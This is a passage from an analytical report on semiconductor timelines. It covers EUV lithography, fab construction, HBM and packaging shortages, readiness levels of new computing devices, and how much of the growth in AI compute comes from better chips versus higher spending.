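| FinFET | 1989, Hitachi's DELTA transistor | 2011, Intel's 22nm process | 22 years |
| Gate-all-around | 1988, Toshiba's surrounding-gate transistor | 2022, Samsung's 3nm process | 34 years |
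| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1986, first image at the Japanese telecoms company NTT | 2019, Samsung and TSMC | 33 years |

The average gap is about 24 years, but the starting dates are debatable. For example, Toshiba's 1988 transistor stood upright, whereas current ones use a stack of horizontal sheets. IBM and its partners showed a test chip with stacked sheets in 2017, only five years before Samsung began production.

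Engineers also did not spend all of those years on development. Nobody needed gate-all-around transistors in 1988, because simpler ones still worked. TSMC remained the leading manufacturer even though it kept using FinFETs until N2, three years after Samsung switched. So these gaps overstate how long a determined effort would take. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is better evidence, because several companies tried to speed it up for more than 20 years.

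### What took so long with extreme ultraviolet lithography

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Before EUV, the most advanced machines used deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT presented the first EUV image at a Japanese physics conference in 1986. VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that the audience seemed not to believe him. That year, reviewers for the US government rejected a similar proposal from AT&T Bell Laboratories, partly because they thought chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. Kinoshita's first image had a resolution of only 4 micrometres, but by 1990 AT&T had printed patterns of 0.05 micrometres, according to the review *EUV Lithography*. The basic physics therefore worked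 29 years before the first products, and most of that time went into making EUV fast and reliable enough for a factory.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so engineers had to put the whole machine in a vacuum and replace its lenses with mirrors. They also needed a new light source, new masks and new light-sensitive film.

The light source took longest. The best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors, 0.7^10 of it remains, or less than 3%. The time to expose a wafer depends on how much light is left:

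exposure time = energy needed per unit of area × area ÷ power reaching the wafer

Suppose the film needs 20 millijoules per square centimetre. A standard wafer has an area of about 700 square centimetres, so exposing it takes about 14 joules. That takes 14 seconds if one watt reaches the wafer, but 23 minutes if only a hundredth of a watt does.

A prototype EUV machine in 2006 needed 23 hours for a single wafer. Nanowerk (2014) reported that production required 100 to 125 wafers an hour or more, over 2,000 times as fast, and that the main obstacle was the lack of a reliable light source. In late 2012, ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, a maker of light sources, and the two then solved the problem with the German laser company Trumpf. Their solution was to fire powerful lasers at 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second, which turns the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light.

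The optics were hard to develop because each mirror consists of many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and small errors in the layers blur the image. Contamination also dulls the mirrors over time. VerWey reports that the German optics company Zeiss and a research institute made early breakthroughs with these coatings in 2000, but engineers still listed the lifetime of the optics among the unsolved problems years later.

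An EUV mask is also a mirror, with the pattern on top. A defect buried in its layers can spoil the same spot on every chip printed with it. Manufacturers therefore needed nearly perfect blank masks, new machines to inspect them, and a way to keep dust off the mask during use.

The light-sensitive film, or resist, had to meet conflicting demands. A more sensitive resist needs less light, which speeds up the machine. But with less light, random variations in where it lands matter more, and the printed lines have rougher edges. A weak light source made this trade-off worse. *EUV lithography* (Kemp and Wurm, 2006) still described the requirements in all four areas as very challenging when suppliers were already delivering the first test machines.

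The schedule for EUV lithography slipped repeatedly. In 1997, Intel set up a consortium called EUV LLC, which aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006. Suppliers then promised production machines by 2009, but ASML shipped the first in 2013. Products made with EUV didn't go on sale until 2019, 22 years after the consortium was set up.

Money and commercial choices account for some of EUV's delay. The US Department of Energy stopped funding its national EUV programme in the mid-1990s, and a 1997 industry task force ranked EUV fourth among possible successors to deep ultraviolet lithography. Engineers also found ways to print finer features with deep ultraviolet light by using several exposures, which made EUV less urgent. Canon had stopped developing EUV by 2009 and Nikon stopped in 2011, so only ASML remained. But Intel had funded the work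 generously for years, and more money in 2005 couldn't have bought a light source with enough power, because nobody knew how to build one.

High-NA EUV machines, the next kind of EUV machine, print finer patterns by collecting light over a wider angle. ASML shipped the first one to Intel in December 2023. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

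### How long it takes to build and equip a factory

Once a process works, a company still needs a chip factory, or fab, to use it in. The work starts with permits and a building called the shell, which accounts for 20% to 40% of the capital cost of a new site. Inside the shell, builders install a clean room, where filters keep dust away from the wafers. Semiconductor Digest describes a large fab with 40,000 square metres of clean room and 2,000 machines. Each machine has about 50 connections for power, gases, chemicals and other supplies, so the fab has roughly 100,000. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and arrives in 40 freight containers.

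Engineers must then qualify the fab, which means adjusting the machines until test wafers match those from an established factory. Two or three full rounds of test wafers, at 10 to 16 weeks each, would take about five to eleven months. Customers usually also test their own chips from the new site.

This later work can take longer than construction does at many factories. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026. In October, it was still moving in and installing machines, and it planned to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That schedule leaves at least 15 months between finishing the building and starting volume production.

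| Period measured | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction to production, average for 2010–2020 | 642 days, or 21 months | 918 days, or 30 months |
| Permits and design to first production, estimates by the engineering company Exyte | 19–20 months | 38 months |

In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) calculated the averages in the first row from a database of 635 new fabs worldwide. These averages exclude time spent getting permits and expansions of existing fabs, and they include simpler factories than TSMC's. Exyte's figures in the second row include permits, so they should be longer. They are longer for the United States but not for Taiwan, which suggests that Exyte had especially fast projects in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders who don't work around the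 clock.

Companies also delay new factories for commercial reasons. Intel first planned to open its Ohio fab in 2025. TrendForce reported a delay to the end of 2026, and Intel has since postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031 to match its finances and demand.

A new process also has to start near the researchers who developed it, because production teams have to work closely with them. TSMC therefore reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process. The Arizona fab will use N3, which will be almost five years old when production starts there. Building more factories abroad thus first increases the supply of chips made with established processes.

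### Memory and packaging

In late 2026, AI chip companies are short of almost everything, including N3 wafers. Manufacturers can fix some of these shortages with money and a few years of building factories, because they already have a working product. More factories wouldn't fix the other shortages, because no manufacturer can yet make the product well enough.

Advanced packaging is limited mainly by capacity. In July, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's competing technology because it might meet some of the demand. In October, he said TSMC still couldn't fully meet demand for CoWoS despite large expansions every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). TSMC already knows how to make these packages, and 周 reports that it produces ones 5.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine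 exposes at once, with a yield of at least 98%. It is still developing a package 14 times the exposure area, with room for as many as 20 memory stacks, which it plans for 2028. Building more capacity wouldn't make that package available today, because the technology isn't ready.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also mostly a capacity problem. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant he had seen in 25 years. Memory makers can shift production from ordinary memory to HBM, but Micron has estimated that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area for the same amount of data. The newest HBM also depends on TSMC, which uses its N3 process to make base dies, the chips at the bottom of the stacks, so more memory factories alone might not be enough.

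SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Memory makers benefit when customers believe this, because those customers sign long contracts at high prices. But given the construction schedules, the shortage will probably last at least another year or two. At the start of 2026, SK Hynix planned to open the first fab at its new Yongin site in 2027, Micron expected first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start its next large plant in Pyeongtaek in 2028. Each plant will then need time to qualify and ramp up production. Rubin's memory problems were also technical, because Nvidia wanted HBM4 that ran faster than the industry standard.

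Companies could prevent some capacity shortages by building earlier, but they would risk having empty factories. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every customer plans to win. TSMC sends people to check whether data centres are progressing fast enough to use its chips. It used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, but it is adding more for N3 because of demand from AI. In July, it raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

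Spending produces results much faster when the technology already works. In October 2026, TSMC announced another fab in Tainan for its N3 process and scheduled volume production for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed a total of $6 billion to ASML, mainly for EUV, which still lacked a bright enough light source. The first products made with EUV came seven years later.

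## How long do new kinds of computing device take to reach AI data centres?

Extreme ultraviolet lithography took 33 years to go from a first image to volume production, yet it only improved the way factories print ordinary transistors. A new kind of computing device needs its own circuits and software, and often a new manufacturing process. Researchers have worked on the main candidates for 15 years or more, but none does a noticeable share of the computing in AI data centres. Optical links and wafer-scale chips have reached these data centres, largely because they left the transistors and most of the software unchanged.

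### The nine technology readiness levels

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), from 1 to 9. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, agency researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974 with seven levels, and NASA adopted nine in the 1990s. In 1999 the US congressional audit office, GAO, recommended the scale for weapons programmes. It had found that few programmes can start with immature technology and still finish on time and within budget.

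Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, defined the levels for spacecraft. For a device that computes with a new kind of memory cell, they translate roughly as follows:

| Level | NASA's definition, shortened | What it would mean for a computing device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | A material changes its resistance when a voltage is applied, and keeps the new value |
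| 2 | Concept formulated | Someone proposes using that resistance to store and multiply a number |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A single cell works |
| 4 | Component tested in the laboratory | A small array multiplies correctly, with laboratory instruments supplying the signals |
| 5 | Component tested in a relevant environment | The array works on a silicon chip with its control circuits, at realistic temperatures |
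| 6 | Prototype tested in a relevant environment | A complete chip from a commercial factory runs a real neural network |
| 7 | Prototype tested in space | Prototype servers run a customer's own work in its data centre |
| 8 | Final system qualified | The final chip passes reliability tests, the yield is acceptable and a compiler translates customers' models for it |
| 9 | System proven in use | Thousands of chips serve users for months without unexpected failures |

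Most of the money goes into the later steps. Mankins expects levels 4 and 5 each to cost several times as much as the level before it, and level 8 typically costs the most.

A system can't be more mature than its least mature part. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) applies this rule to machine learning software. By the same rule, a chip with excellent memory cells but no working compiler is still a laboratory prototype.

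### Do readiness levels predict dates?

The best-known measurements come from a 1999 study in which NASA staff recalled how long 19 aeronautical technologies had spent between levels. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It’s All Rocket Science*, list the times. Twelve of the technologies have figures for all eight steps, and adding those up gives the following totals:

| Steps | Shortest | Median | Longest |
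|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to level 9 | 3.4 years | 14 years | 47 years |
| Level 4 to level 9 | 2 years | 10 years | 42 years |
| Level 6 to level 9 | 1.3 years | 5 years | 19 years |

A forecaster who knew only that a device had reached level 4 could therefore expect it to enter service 2 to 42 years later. Even that range is too optimistic, because the researchers picked technologies that had succeeded. They also relied on people's memories. Their data covered aircraft parts rather than chips, although Crépin and colleagues found similar times between levels for equipment that processes nuclear materials.

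Fast progress in the laboratory is also weak evidence that a device will reach customers soon. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, found that technologies that moved quickly from readiness level 2 to 3 also tended to move quickly from 3 to 4, with a correlation of 0.91. But the times for the steps after level 6 had almost no relationship to the times for the early steps. They suggest that this is because a different organisation often takes over at that point to build a product.

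The numbers on the scale are only ranks, so the distance from 3 to 4 may be far smaller than the distance from 7 to 8. Several studies claimed that readiness levels explain 90% or more of the variation in cost or delay, but when the risk analyst Edmund Conrow redid some of these calculations, he got much lower figures, in one case 2%. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, note that panels of experts still assign projects their levels by hand, and do so inconsistently.

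The scale also leaves out much of what decides whether anyone buys the product. *Total Technology Readiness Level* (Yu, Wahls and colleagues) describes riblets, a grooved film that reduces drag on an aircraft's skin. NASA flew them in 1986, measured 8% less drag and rated them at level 6. Airlines still hadn't widely adopted them 35 years later, partly because of doubts about wear and maintenance. For a new chip, the equivalent doubts are about price, yield and software.

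A finished idea sometimes has to wait for other technology. Ford took 16 years to bring voice controls for cars from level 3 to level 9, and spent the first ten waiting for fast processors and cheap memory.

### Where analogue computing gets stuck

Analogue in-memory computing shows why a working array is so far from a useful chip. The idea is to avoid fetching a model's weights from memory by doing the multiplication where they are stored. Each weight is the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. The cells sit where the rows and columns of a grid of wires cross. A voltage on a row drives a current through each of its cells, and the currents in a column add up:

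current in a column = sum over all rows of (conductance of the cell × voltage on the row)

A neural network layer computes this same sum. A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once, without moving any weights.

Many designs use memristors, cells whose resistance changes under a strong enough voltage and then keeps its new value. Engineers had seen such switching since the 1960s, but interest grew rapidly in 2008, when HP connected it to a 1971 theory by Leon Chua. In 2010 HP said it expected to sell memristor memory by 2013, but it never did. Panasonic started selling microcontrollers with this kind of memory in 2013, so products have used the cells for plain storage for over a decade. Storage only has to distinguish two resistances, while analogue computing needs many distinct resistances per cell, all of which must stay accurate.

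*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, a review from November 2026, still lists the main problems as variation between cells, inaccurate programming and the overhead of converting signals. It adds that precision and size are even greater problems for circuits that solve whole equations in memory.

The conversion problem arises because the rest of the machine is digital. If the 256 rows carry 8-bit inputs and each cell stores 4 bits, the exact sum in a column can need 20 bits. A converter that precise would be slow and use a lot of power, since each extra bit multiplies the energy by roughly two or more. Designers therefore use a coarser converter and lose some of the sum's precision. Neural networks tolerate some of this error, especially if developers train them with similar noise.

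Faulty cells become a bigger problem as arrays grow. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), a review of memristors for cameras, contrasts laboratory arrays of under 1,000 cells with products that need about a million. If 99.8% of cells work, a laboratory array has one or two faulty cells, but a 1,280-by-720 array has about 1,843. More cells fail during use. Simulations don't predict all of these faults because their models of the cells are incomplete, as *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026) points out.

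Memristors also wear out. The company Weebit Nano has passed automotive stress tests with a memory qualified for 100,000 writes. If a training run updated every weight a million times, such cells would reach their limit a tenth of the way through. They are better suited to running finished models, but the chip still needs ordinary memory for the KV cache.

Capacity is the last obstacle for data centres. IBM's 2023 analogue chip held 35 million cells, and its researchers needed five chips to run a speech model with 45 million weights. TetraMem, a Silicon Valley start-up, has since taped out a chip that can hold 64 million 4-bit weights, according to *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026). The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples would need about 1,100 of TetraMem's chips.

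TetraMem isn't aiming at data centres yet. Its previous chip passed its first silicon tests in May 2026, and the company planned to send out evaluation samples in the second half of the year for uses such as audio and wearables (Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone*, 2026). Weebit's own in-memory computing product is at an earlier stage. In November, Turudic described it as a board for AI researchers (*In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026*, 2026). On the scale above, memristor computing is probably at level 5 or 6. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) found that prototypes had grown faster than Moore's law but had not achieved commercial success.

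The analogue companies closest to the market have avoided new memory cells. EnCharge stores charge on capacitors that factories can build from a chip's normal metal wiring. Its EN100 comes on a small card that fits into a laptop, and the company is aiming for 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts, according to *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026). Mythic uses flash memory, and its supplier has shipped 150 billion cells of the type Mythic chose for its next chips, according to the company release *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

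Mythic still struggled. It started in 2012, launched its first chip in 2020 and ran out of money in 2022. New investors rescued it, and it has since raised $125 million and agreed to develop car chips with Honda. In May, Mythic (2026) announced that it had bought Videantis, a German firm with digital processors and a software stack already in use. An analogue array evidently needs a lot of conventional technology around it before customers can use it.

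### Neuromorphic, photonic and nanotube chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's nerve cells, which stay silent most of the time and send a short pulse when they have received enough input. Carver Mead of Caltech developed the idea in the 1980s. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million artificial neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. Intel followed with Loihi in 2017. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of its second-generation chips in a system called Hala Point, which it still described as a research prototype.

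The hardware worked, so its readiness level was fairly high. But the successful AI models of those years don't use pulses. They do dense arithmetic on every input, which leaves few idle moments in which a pulse-based chip could save energy. IBM dropped pulses in NorthPole, its 2023 successor to TrueNorth, but still placed memory next to the arithmetic circuits. By IBM's measurements, NorthPole was 25 times as energy-efficient at recognising images as a GPU made on a similar process. But each chip holds only 224 megabytes, so IBM needed 16 of them for a language model with 3 billion weights.

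Photonic processors calculate with light. The chip splits a beam, shifts the parts relative to each other and lets them interfere. The brightness of the light that comes out gives the result of a multiplication. The light loses little energy as it passes through the chip. But the data are stored in electronic memory, so the chip has to convert them from electrical signals to light and back.

Joseph Goodman's group at Stanford described an optical multiplier of this general kind in 1978. In 2017, a team at MIT used 56 tiny interferometers on a chip to recognise vowels, and got 77% right, compared with 92% on an ordinary computer. By 2025, a processor from Lightmatter, a company that grew out of that work, could run standard image and language models with nearly the usual accuracy. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. Nvidia's H100,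 then three years old, peaks at 1.4 trillion per watt. Lightmatter has since put most of its effort into optical links. Another company, Q.ANT, installed a photonic processor at a German supercomputing centre in 2025 for evaluation, which arguably puts that processor at level 7.

Carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials are less mature because they replace the transistor itself. A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon about a nanometre wide. Some conduct like metal and can't be switched off, so manufacturers need either extremely pure supplies or circuits that tolerate the metallic ones.

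Researchers built the first nanotube transistors in 1998, a computer with 178 of them in 2013 and a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 in 2019. The number of transistors roughly doubled every year between 2013 and 2019, but that growth hasn't continued. A nanotube chip for AI arithmetic that Peking University presented in 2024 had 3,000. Even if the doubling had continued, nanotube chips wouldn't have matched the 208 billion transistors in Nvidia's Blackwell until about 2042.

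Two-dimensional materials, which are only a few atoms thick, are at a similar stage. The first transistor with a single layer of molybdenum disulphide dates from 2011. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University built a 32-bit processor from 5,900 such transistors. It ran at kilohertz speeds, around a million times slower than a modern chip. Both technologies are probably at level 4.

### 3D XPoint: a device that reached level 9 and failed

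Intel and Micron announced a new memory called 3D XPoint in 2015. Like flash, it kept its contents without power, but a computer could address its cells individually. The companies claimed it was up to 1,000 times faster than flash and ten times denser than ordinary working memory (DRAM).

Intel began selling drives with 3D XPoint in 2017 under the name Optane, and memory modules in 2019. The drives responded roughly ten times faster than flash drives, an impressive gain but far short of 1,000 times. Much of the response time came from the drive's connection to the computer and the software, which a faster memory cell couldn't speed up. The modules worked only with certain Intel processors, and programmers had to change their software to get the full benefit.

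Optane cost much more than flash and was slower than DRAM, so it suited only buyers who needed something in between. There were too few of these buyers to keep the factory busy, so costs stayed high. Micron pulled out in March 2021. Intel followed in July 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

By then customers had run Optane in data centres for years, so it was at the top of the readiness scale. NASA designed the scale for missions with a single buyer who has already decided to pay. In a market, a working device also has to beat an alternative that keeps getting cheaper.

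### Why optical links and wafer-scale chips succeeded

Silicon photonics uses chip-manufacturing methods to make optical parts. In 2004, Intel demonstrated a fast silicon modulator, a device that turns electrical signals into pulses of light. Intel shipped its first optical modules for data centres in 2016, and by about 2024 it had shipped more than eight million of the chips inside them.

Photonic processors use many of the same parts as optical links, but the links were much easier to adopt. Their modules fit into standard sockets, so a customer could replace a few cables without changing the servers or software. The signal had to be converted only once at each end. Copper was also becoming less suitable as data rates rose, because a plain copper cable reaches about 5 metres at 25 gigabits per second per channel but only about 1 metre at 200. In 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with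 the optical parts inside the package, next to the switch chip, so light is now replacing copper over shorter distances.

A wafer-scale chip takes up nearly a whole wafer, which would normally yield dozens of chips. The computer designer Gene Amdahl raised over $200 million in the early 1980s to build one, but gave up a few years later. Cerebras succeeded in 2019, four years after its founding, with a chip of 462 square centimetres.

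At the 0.1 defects per square centimetre of the earlier yield example, such a chip would have about 46 defects and practically no chance of being perfect. Cerebras divided the wafer into about 400,000 small identical cores with some spares, and routed the connections around any that failed, so losing 46 hardly matters. The company also had to invent new packaging, cooling and power supplies, but TSMC made the transistors on an existing process. When TSMC moved from 16nm to 7nm and then 5nm, Cerebras could follow. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028.

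| Technology | Early demonstration | Later milestone | What decided its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memristor computing | 2008, HP's memristor | 2026, TetraMem's first silicon tests at 22nm | Varying cells, signal conversion and small capacity |
| Neuromorphic chips | 1980s, Mead's circuits | 2024, Hala Point research system | Leading AI models don't use pulses |
| Photonic processors | 1978, Stanford's optical multiplier | 2025, installation for evaluation in Germany | Conversion between light and electricity |
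| Nanotube transistors | 1998, single transistors | 2019, processor with 14,000 transistors | Purity and manufacturing |
| 3D XPoint | 2015, public announcement | 2022, Intel's withdrawal | Too few buyers at its price |
| Silicon photonic links | 2004, Intel's fast modulator | 2016, sales to data centres | Standard sockets, and copper's shrinking reach |
| Wafer-scale chips | Early 1980s, Amdahl's attempt | 2019, Cerebras' first chip | Ordinary transistors and spare cores |

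Of the seven cases, the two that succeeded each required solving one difficult problem and used existing suppliers for the rest of the system. Memristor and photonic processors require solving several problems at once, and they have to keep their advantage over GPUs in the meantime. Seven cases can't prove a rule, though, and it's easy to find reasons for success in hindsight.

### The moving target

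A new device has to compete with the chips on sale when it arrives. Suppose it is ten times as good as today's best chip on some measure, such as operations per joule, and that the best chip improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. Then

advantage after t years = 10 ÷ 1.35^t

After five years the incumbent is 4.5 times better than it was at the start, and the new device's advantage has shrunk to 2.2 times. The two are level after about 7.7 years. After ten years the incumbent is 20 times better than it was at the start, and the new device is half as good as the incumbent.

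The calculation assumes that the incumbent keeps up a steady pace and that the new device doesn't improve at all before its launch. The rate of 1.35 is slightly below the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for the energy efficiency of leading AI chips. Other assumptions change the result a lot:

| Assumption | Advantage after 5 years | Advantage after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent improves 1.35x a year | 2.2x | 0.5x |
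| Incumbent improves 1.2x a year | 4.0x | 1.6x |
| Incumbent improves 1.35x a year, new device 1.15x | 4.5x | 2.0x |

A new device can often share some of the incumbent's gains. For example, if researchers find a way to use 4-bit numbers, an analogue chip may benefit too. The third row is therefore more realistic for devices that TSMC can make on its normal processes, and the first row is more realistic for devices that need their own process.

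The tenfold advantage must also apply to the whole system, and laboratory results usually cover only part of it. Suppose multiplication uses half of a computer's energy and a new device cuts that energy to a tenth. The total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, a 1.8-fold advantage. The incumbent technology, improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, would match that in two years.

Buyers also want a good reason to rewrite their software and trust a new supplier. If they insist on a threefold advantage and the device needs ten more years, it must be 60 times better than today's chips. AI models may change in the meantime, a risk that Luc Van den hove, chief executive of the Belgian research centre imec, stressed in 2025.

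A company's claimed advantage depends on which existing chip it uses for comparison. Mythic says its next chips will do 120 trillion operations per second per watt and be up to 100 times as efficient as GPUs. Together, these figures imply a GPU that does 1.2 trillion. At 8-bit precision, the H100 of 2022 has a peak of about 2.8 trillion and Blackwell about 4.5 trillion, so Mythic's chips would be about 42 times as efficient as the H100 and 27 times as efficient as Blackwell. Mythic may be counting the energy used to move data, which peak figures leave out. If so, its comparison is fairer than it looks. But its chip isn't on sale yet, and Blackwell already has a successor.

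### Can new devices deliver a thousandfold gain by 2035?

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic in their roadmap *AI+HW 2035*. They set a target of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, measured in "intelligence per joule", or useful results per unit of energy. They predict a 100-fold gain in five years with high confidence and the full 1,000-fold gain in six to ten years with moderate confidence. Their suggested path multiplies three factors:

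10 (algorithms and models) × 20 (silicon and how well systems use it) × 5 (whole systems) = 1,000

For the next two to five years, the roadmap relies on familiar technology, such as specialised digital chips, faster high-bandwidth memory and stacked chips. It places photonic processors, wider use of analogue computing and dense 3D stacking of memory and logic six to ten years away. It lists new transistor materials for the same period, but only "if manufacturable at scale". According to the roadmap, noise and drift remain largely unsolved in large arrays of many new memory cells.

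Those dates fit poorly with the predicted gains. A 100-fold gain in the first five years means improving by a factor of 2.5 every year, while the remaining tenfold gain in the next five years requires a factor of only 1.6. So most of the improvement would have to come before the new devices arrive.

The twentyfold gain from silicon doesn't require new kinds of device either. It works out at 35% a year for ten years, and Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year would give a 29-fold gain over the same period. Part of the twentyfold gain comes from better use of existing chips. Chen and colleagues write that real systems often run at only 5% to 20% of capacity, and they aim for at least 60%. The other gain, 50-fold from algorithms and systems, works out at about 50% a year. That isn't an extreme demand, because algorithmic efficiency rose 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, or roughly 70% a year.

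The trend in silicon could slow down, though. New manufacturing processes account for only a modest part of it, and chip designers have already gone from 16 bits per number to 4, so they can't make many more cuts like that. If ordinary chips fall behind the trend, new devices would be more valuable and, by the moving-target calculation, would also compete more easily.

If the best analogue chips are at level 6 now, the median of five years from the NASA data would bring them into service around 2031. But that sample includes only technologies that succeeded, and the slowest took 19 years. Analogue chips would also probably reach laptops and cars before data centres, then need time to ramp up and more years to displace installed GPUs. Some could well be working in data centres by 2035, but they are unlikely to account for much of the total efficiency gain by then. Nanotube and two-dimensional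 transistors are very unlikely to contribute at all. Optical links are more likely to contribute because they are already on sale, and the roadmap's estimate of six to ten years for links within and between chips may be too long.

The roadmap is partly an appeal for governments to fund long-term research in photonics and analogue AI, and its authors include people from EnCharge and SEMRON, which both develop analogue chips. Its milestones are also inconsistent. One chapter defines success in ten years as a gain of more than 100-fold in energy efficiency, a tenth of the headline figure. A 100-fold gain by 2035 would require efficiency to improve by a factor of only 1.6 a year, which the industry could plausibly achieve with better versions of the chips it already makes.

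## How much of the growth in AI computing power comes from better chips?

Based on Epoch AI's sales estimates, better chips account for roughly a third of the growth in AI computing power sold between 2023 and 2025, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The split changes a lot from year to year. In 2024, companies mostly bought more of an existing chip, Nvidia's H100, and better chips accounted for only about 15% of the growth. In 2025, they moved to its successor, Blackwell, and the share rose to 57%.

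### Growth per chip, per dollar and in total

Peak performance per chip grows faster than performance per dollar because newer chips cost more. Total capacity grows faster than either because companies also buy more chips each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.6x | 18 months | Since 2015 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49x (90% interval 1.36x to 1.66x) | 1.7 years | Early 2023 to end of 2025 |
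| Computing power sold each quarter | About 2.5x | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Installed base | About 3x | 7 to 8 months | 2025 |

Epoch AI estimates that computing power per chip grows 1.6x a year. An older estimate, which IAPS cites, is a doubling every 28 months, or 1.35x a year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes almost eight years, compared with just under five at 1.6x. The older figure matches a 2023 study that compared chips within a single number format. That method leaves out any gain from switching to shorter number formats, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

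Epoch AI measured performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The recent rate may not last, because three years of data is a short period compared with the life of a chip generation, and since the early 2010s performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or 1.32x a year.

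The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs aren't statistically significant. They might also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia hadn't recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026, the end of the latest quarter Epoch AI considered.

The installed base has grown faster than new sales. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put its growth at 3.3x a year since 2022. The installed base could grow faster than sales for a while because, after sales grew sixfold in 2023, the stock of older chips was small compared with each year's purchases.

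All of these capacity figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so most of the estimates have a 90% interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end. The estimates include delivered chips that are still waiting for a data centre.

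### More chips or better ones?

Dividing the 2.5x growth in capacity by the 1.6x growth in performance per chip gives a quick estimate of growth in the number of chips, about 1.6x a year. Better chips would then supply half of the growth in capacity, or a third using the older 1.35x figure for performance per chip.

But these rates measure different things. The per-chip trend covers designs released since 2015, including ones that hardly anyone bought. The capacity trend covers chips sold since 2024, when many buyers were still ordering a 2022 design.

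Epoch AI's spending data allow a better comparison, because the same chips appear on both sides:

computing power sold = spending × performance per dollar

Since the two factors multiply, the shares below use logarithms, so that a fourfold increase counts as twice as much as a twofold one.

| Years compared | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold | Share from performance per dollar |
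|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1x | 1.23x | 3.8x | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6x | 1.91x | 3.1x | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.0x | 2.35x | 11.9x | 35% |

Total growth was similar in 2024 and 2025, but it came from very different sources. In 2024, when there was no new generation to buy, companies tripled their spending. A forecaster who looked only at that year would have concluded that new chips hardly matter, while looking only at 2025 would have suggested that they matter a great deal.

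The shares are approximate. Epoch AI's data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in 2024, so the estimate of spending growth that year is somewhat too high. The researchers also assume that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so the price cut counts as better performance per dollar even though the chip was the same. They price Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their suppliers, which makes these chips look cheaper than Nvidia's.

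Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar result for the 2023 boom. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold 4.5 times as many AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 as in the first quarter of 2023, and 6.2 times as much computing power. The average chip was therefore only 1.4 times as powerful, which accounts for 17% of the growth. By the third quarter of 2024, the average chip's power had fallen by about 6% because Nvidia was selling more H20s, which are made for the Chinese market and have 15% of an H100's performance.

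Google's recent purchases of computing power also grew mainly because it bought more chips. Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI. Better chips accounted for about 28% of that increase.

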